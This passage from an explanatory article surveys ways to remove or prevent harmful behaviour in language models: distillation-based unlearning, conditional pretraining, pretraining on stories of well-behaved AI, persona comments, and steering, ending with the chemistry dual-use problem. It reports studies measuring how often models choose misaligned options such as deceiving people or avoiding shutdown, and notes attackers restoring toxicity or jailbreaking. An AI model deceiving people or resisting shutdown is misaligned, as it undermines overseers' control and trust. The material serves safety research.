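Here *N* is random noise. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, a weight of 0.5 becomes 0.2 plus a little noise. The damaged model then learns from the undamaged one until it recovers at least 95% of its performance on the tasks it should keep. Raising α slows relearning of the removed material but makes the repair take longer. At the strongest setting, the repaired model resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data.

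Lee and colleagues estimate that UNDO takes 60 to 80% as much computation as retraining, but they measured this in training steps, and every distillation step also has to run the teacher. By a common rule of thumb, running the teacher adds about a third to the computation when teacher and student are the same size, which raises the range to roughly 80 to 107%. The reduction in labeling is more dependable. UNDO needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, whereas filtering requires a decision about every document. Developers who already distill a large model into a smaller one can apply unlearning to the large one first with little extra computation.

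The results were less impressive on a realistic model. With Gemma 2 2B and the WMDP questions, UNDO slowed relearning but lowered general knowledge by 4.88% on average, and other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect the repair was too short, since it used only 0.015% as much text as the original pretraining.

Distillation removes only behavior that the teacher never shows, which seriously limits its use with safety-trained models. If safety training changes only the first few words of a chat model's replies, and the distillation text includes harmful answers, the student will learn to continue those answers. Similarly, a model that is polite in chat but still continues angry forum threads as it did before safety training would teach its student to do the same. Developers would first have to suppress the behavior in the teacher wherever the distillation text could bring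 it out.

### Acting during pretraining

Developers could also try to keep the habit from forming. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) was an early test of this on models with 124 million parameters. Its best method, *conditional training*, used an automatic classifier to score each sentence of the pretraining text, then put a "good" or "bad" marker in front of it. The model learned from both kinds of sentence, but started from the "good" marker when generating text.

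This cut the average toxicity score from 0.0141 to 0.0011 without hurting performance on most language tests. Filtering out the bad text also worked, but in two of the three tasks it reduced general ability more than any other method.

They then compared this with the usual order, in which a model learns the bad behavior and later training tries to undo it. For leaks of personal information, a model trained with markers throughout pretraining scored 0.0013 (lower is better). Adding the markers only for the second half gave 0.0018, and only for the last tenth gave 0.0023. The models that got markers later also saw far fewer of them, so the differences could come from the amount of feedback as well as its timing.

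Conditional training uses a label to separate the behavior from the ability, but it removes neither. The model can still write toxic text after the "bad" marker, and Korbak and colleagues found that an attacker could keep raising the toxicity scores with better prompts.

More recent studies use much larger models and supply good examples. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) asked whether models learn to misbehave from what people write about AI. They pretrained models of 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens and gave them thousands of scenarios, each with two choices, one of them misaligned, such as deceiving people or avoiding shutdown. The table shows how often each model picked the misaligned choice before any post-training. The unfamiliar scenarios came from sources that the synthetic documents didn't cover.

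| Pretraining text | Familiar scenarios | Unfamiliar scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| 1% synthetic stories of misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| 1% synthetic stories of well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples, in the form of stories, helped far more than removing bad ones, and the difference remained after identical safety training. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on the stories chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. Adding the stories lowered scores on general tests by 2 to 4 points. However, the models only had to choose between two written options, which is weak evidence of how a model would behave when acting on its own.

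The good stories still helped when Tice and colleagues added them only in the last 1% of training. The post-trained model then chose badly 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% when the stories were included throughout.

In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues intervened at a different stage, inserting short first-person comments into about a tenth of the pretraining documents, half of them harmful and half harmless. Each comment came after a marker showing that the assistant was speaking, and responded to the document according to a written set of values. The model still learned from the harmful documents, but it also learned a separate voice for judging them. Post-training then used the same voice for the chat assistant.

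One study trained models of 3 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens, with the same comments either spread throughout training or held back until the end. Both models saw equal amounts of guidance, which avoids the flaw in the older comparison. Spreading the comments throughout led to better choices in unfamiliar moral dilemmas, while holding them back didn't improve on ordinary pretraining. The gap between the two was about 4 points in a smaller model and 19 in the larger one. Late comments worked at least as well for resisting jailbreaks.

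Minder and colleagues may have reached a different result from Tice and colleagues because they used different tests. Tice and colleagues' scenarios, even the unfamiliar ones, were about AI safety, as were their stories, whereas Minder and colleagues used dilemmas that their comments never targeted. Good behavior in a known type of situation may be easy to teach late, while general priorities may need more time. Minder and colleagues also found that the gains shrank when the post-training replies didn't match the voice from pretraining, so early training isn't enough by itself.

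### Toxic text that makes toxicity easier to control

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, found a reason to keep some toxic text in pretraining data instead of removing it all. They pretrained versions of OLMo-1B on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts from 4chan, a notoriously abusive forum, up to 25% of the total. More 4chan text made the base models more toxic, but it also made toxicity easier to detect from their internal activations.

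Their explanation is that a network has more concepts to represent than dimensions to represent them in, so the directions for different concepts overlap. They define a concept's *entanglement* as its greatest overlap with any other:

$$\mathcal E_i=\max_{j\ne i}|v_i\cdot v_j|$$

where each *v* is a concept's direction, with length 1. In a toy transformer, a concept's entanglement fell sharply as it became more common in the training data. This matters because developers can reduce toxicity by *steering*, which shifts the activations away from the toxic direction as the model writes. If a shift of 5 meets another concept with an overlap of 0.8, it moves that concept by 4. With an overlap of 0.1, it moves it by only 0.5.

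With steering, models trained on a moderate share of 4chan text produced less toxic output than models trained on none, but too much 4chan text made the output more toxic again. This approach also gave a better trade-off between toxicity and general ability than several other methods, including DPO. In Tice and colleagues' experiment, the model whose pretraining included stories of misaligned AI also behaved better after post-training than the one with ordinary pretraining.

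These results favor keeping examples of bad behavior in the training data when the model needs to recognize it. Steering the model away from that behavior doesn't remove it, since anyone who can switch off the steering gets a model that is more toxic than one pretrained on clean text. This makes the approach a poor choice for a model with public weights. The case for keeping examples is also stronger for insults than for weapon recipes, because a model can decline to discuss weapons without knowing how to make one.

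### The chemistry teacher and the poisoner

Chemistry is a harder case than insults. A model that teaches chemistry has to explain how reactions work, how to purify a product and why some substances are poisonous, all of which would also help someone make a poison. Suppose the harmful task has ten steps and the model gets each one right 90% of the time, independently of the others. It then completes the whole task about 35% of the time ($0.9^{10}$).

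Suppose a harmful task has ten steps and a model gets each one right 90% of the time, independently, so it completes the task about 35% of the time. If all ten steps are ordinary chemistry, reducing that to 1% means lowering the accuracy on each step to $0.01^{1/10}$, or 63%, which would make the model a very poor chemistry teacher. But if one step is useful only for the harmful task, developers can leave the other nine at 90% and reduce only that step, to about 2.6%. Developers can separate what to keep from what to remove to the extent that the harmful task has such a step and an attacker can't find it elsewhere.

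Selective updates could remove the special step if it had its own weights. The ability mask would block unlearning of the ordinary steps, but removing the mask would harm the teaching. The deleted subclass of images is a close parallel, as is unlearning hacking with Adaptive-RMU, which also damaged ordinary computer-security knowledge.

Distillation would leave out the special step if the teacher model never output it. But the student would still learn the other nine steps, because the teacher has to explain the rest of chemistry for the student to be able to teach it. The student would also be competent enough in chemistry to learn the missing step from a single document. It might therefore meet the definition of removal, by relearning the step no faster than a model that was never taught it, and still be dangerous.

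Filtering the pretraining text has the same limit. Tice and colleagues cite earlier work in which rigorous filtering left models deeply ignorant of selected technical topics, so developers could probably withhold a particular recipe. But they can't withhold textbook chemistry and still have a model that teaches it. Training on good examples and a well-behaved assistant voice would leave all the chemistry in place and change only how the model uses it, and further training might reverse that change.

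For some requests, no choice of weights, architecture or training data can separate what to keep from what to remove. If a user can combine ten permitted answers into a forbidden one, a model that gives all ten has given the forbidden one too. A model also can't distinguish a student from a poisoner when both type the same question and it receives no other information about them. Refusing half the time would fail the student half the time, and the poisoner could ask again.

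A model can in principle stop insulting users and still explain why a comment is insulting, because a moderator's question about a comment is a different input from a user's provocation. In practice, the habit of insulting users may share weights with useful abilities, which would make it hard to remove without damaging them.

When safe and dangerous knowledge can't be separated, a developer can leave out the advanced chemistry and accept that the model will teach the subject less well. The developer can instead keep the chemistry and train the model to refuse suspicious requests, which preserves more knowledge, but someone may get the model to give the dangerous answers again. The third option is to put safeguards outside the model. A company that runs the model on its own servers can check who is asking, give the full version only to approved laboratories, and use a separate system to watch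 for a series of innocent-looking questions that add up to a recipe. These checks use information that a single question doesn't contain, so they can sometimes distinguish a student from a poisoner when the model can't. They stop working once the weights are public, because anyone who downloads the model can run it without them.
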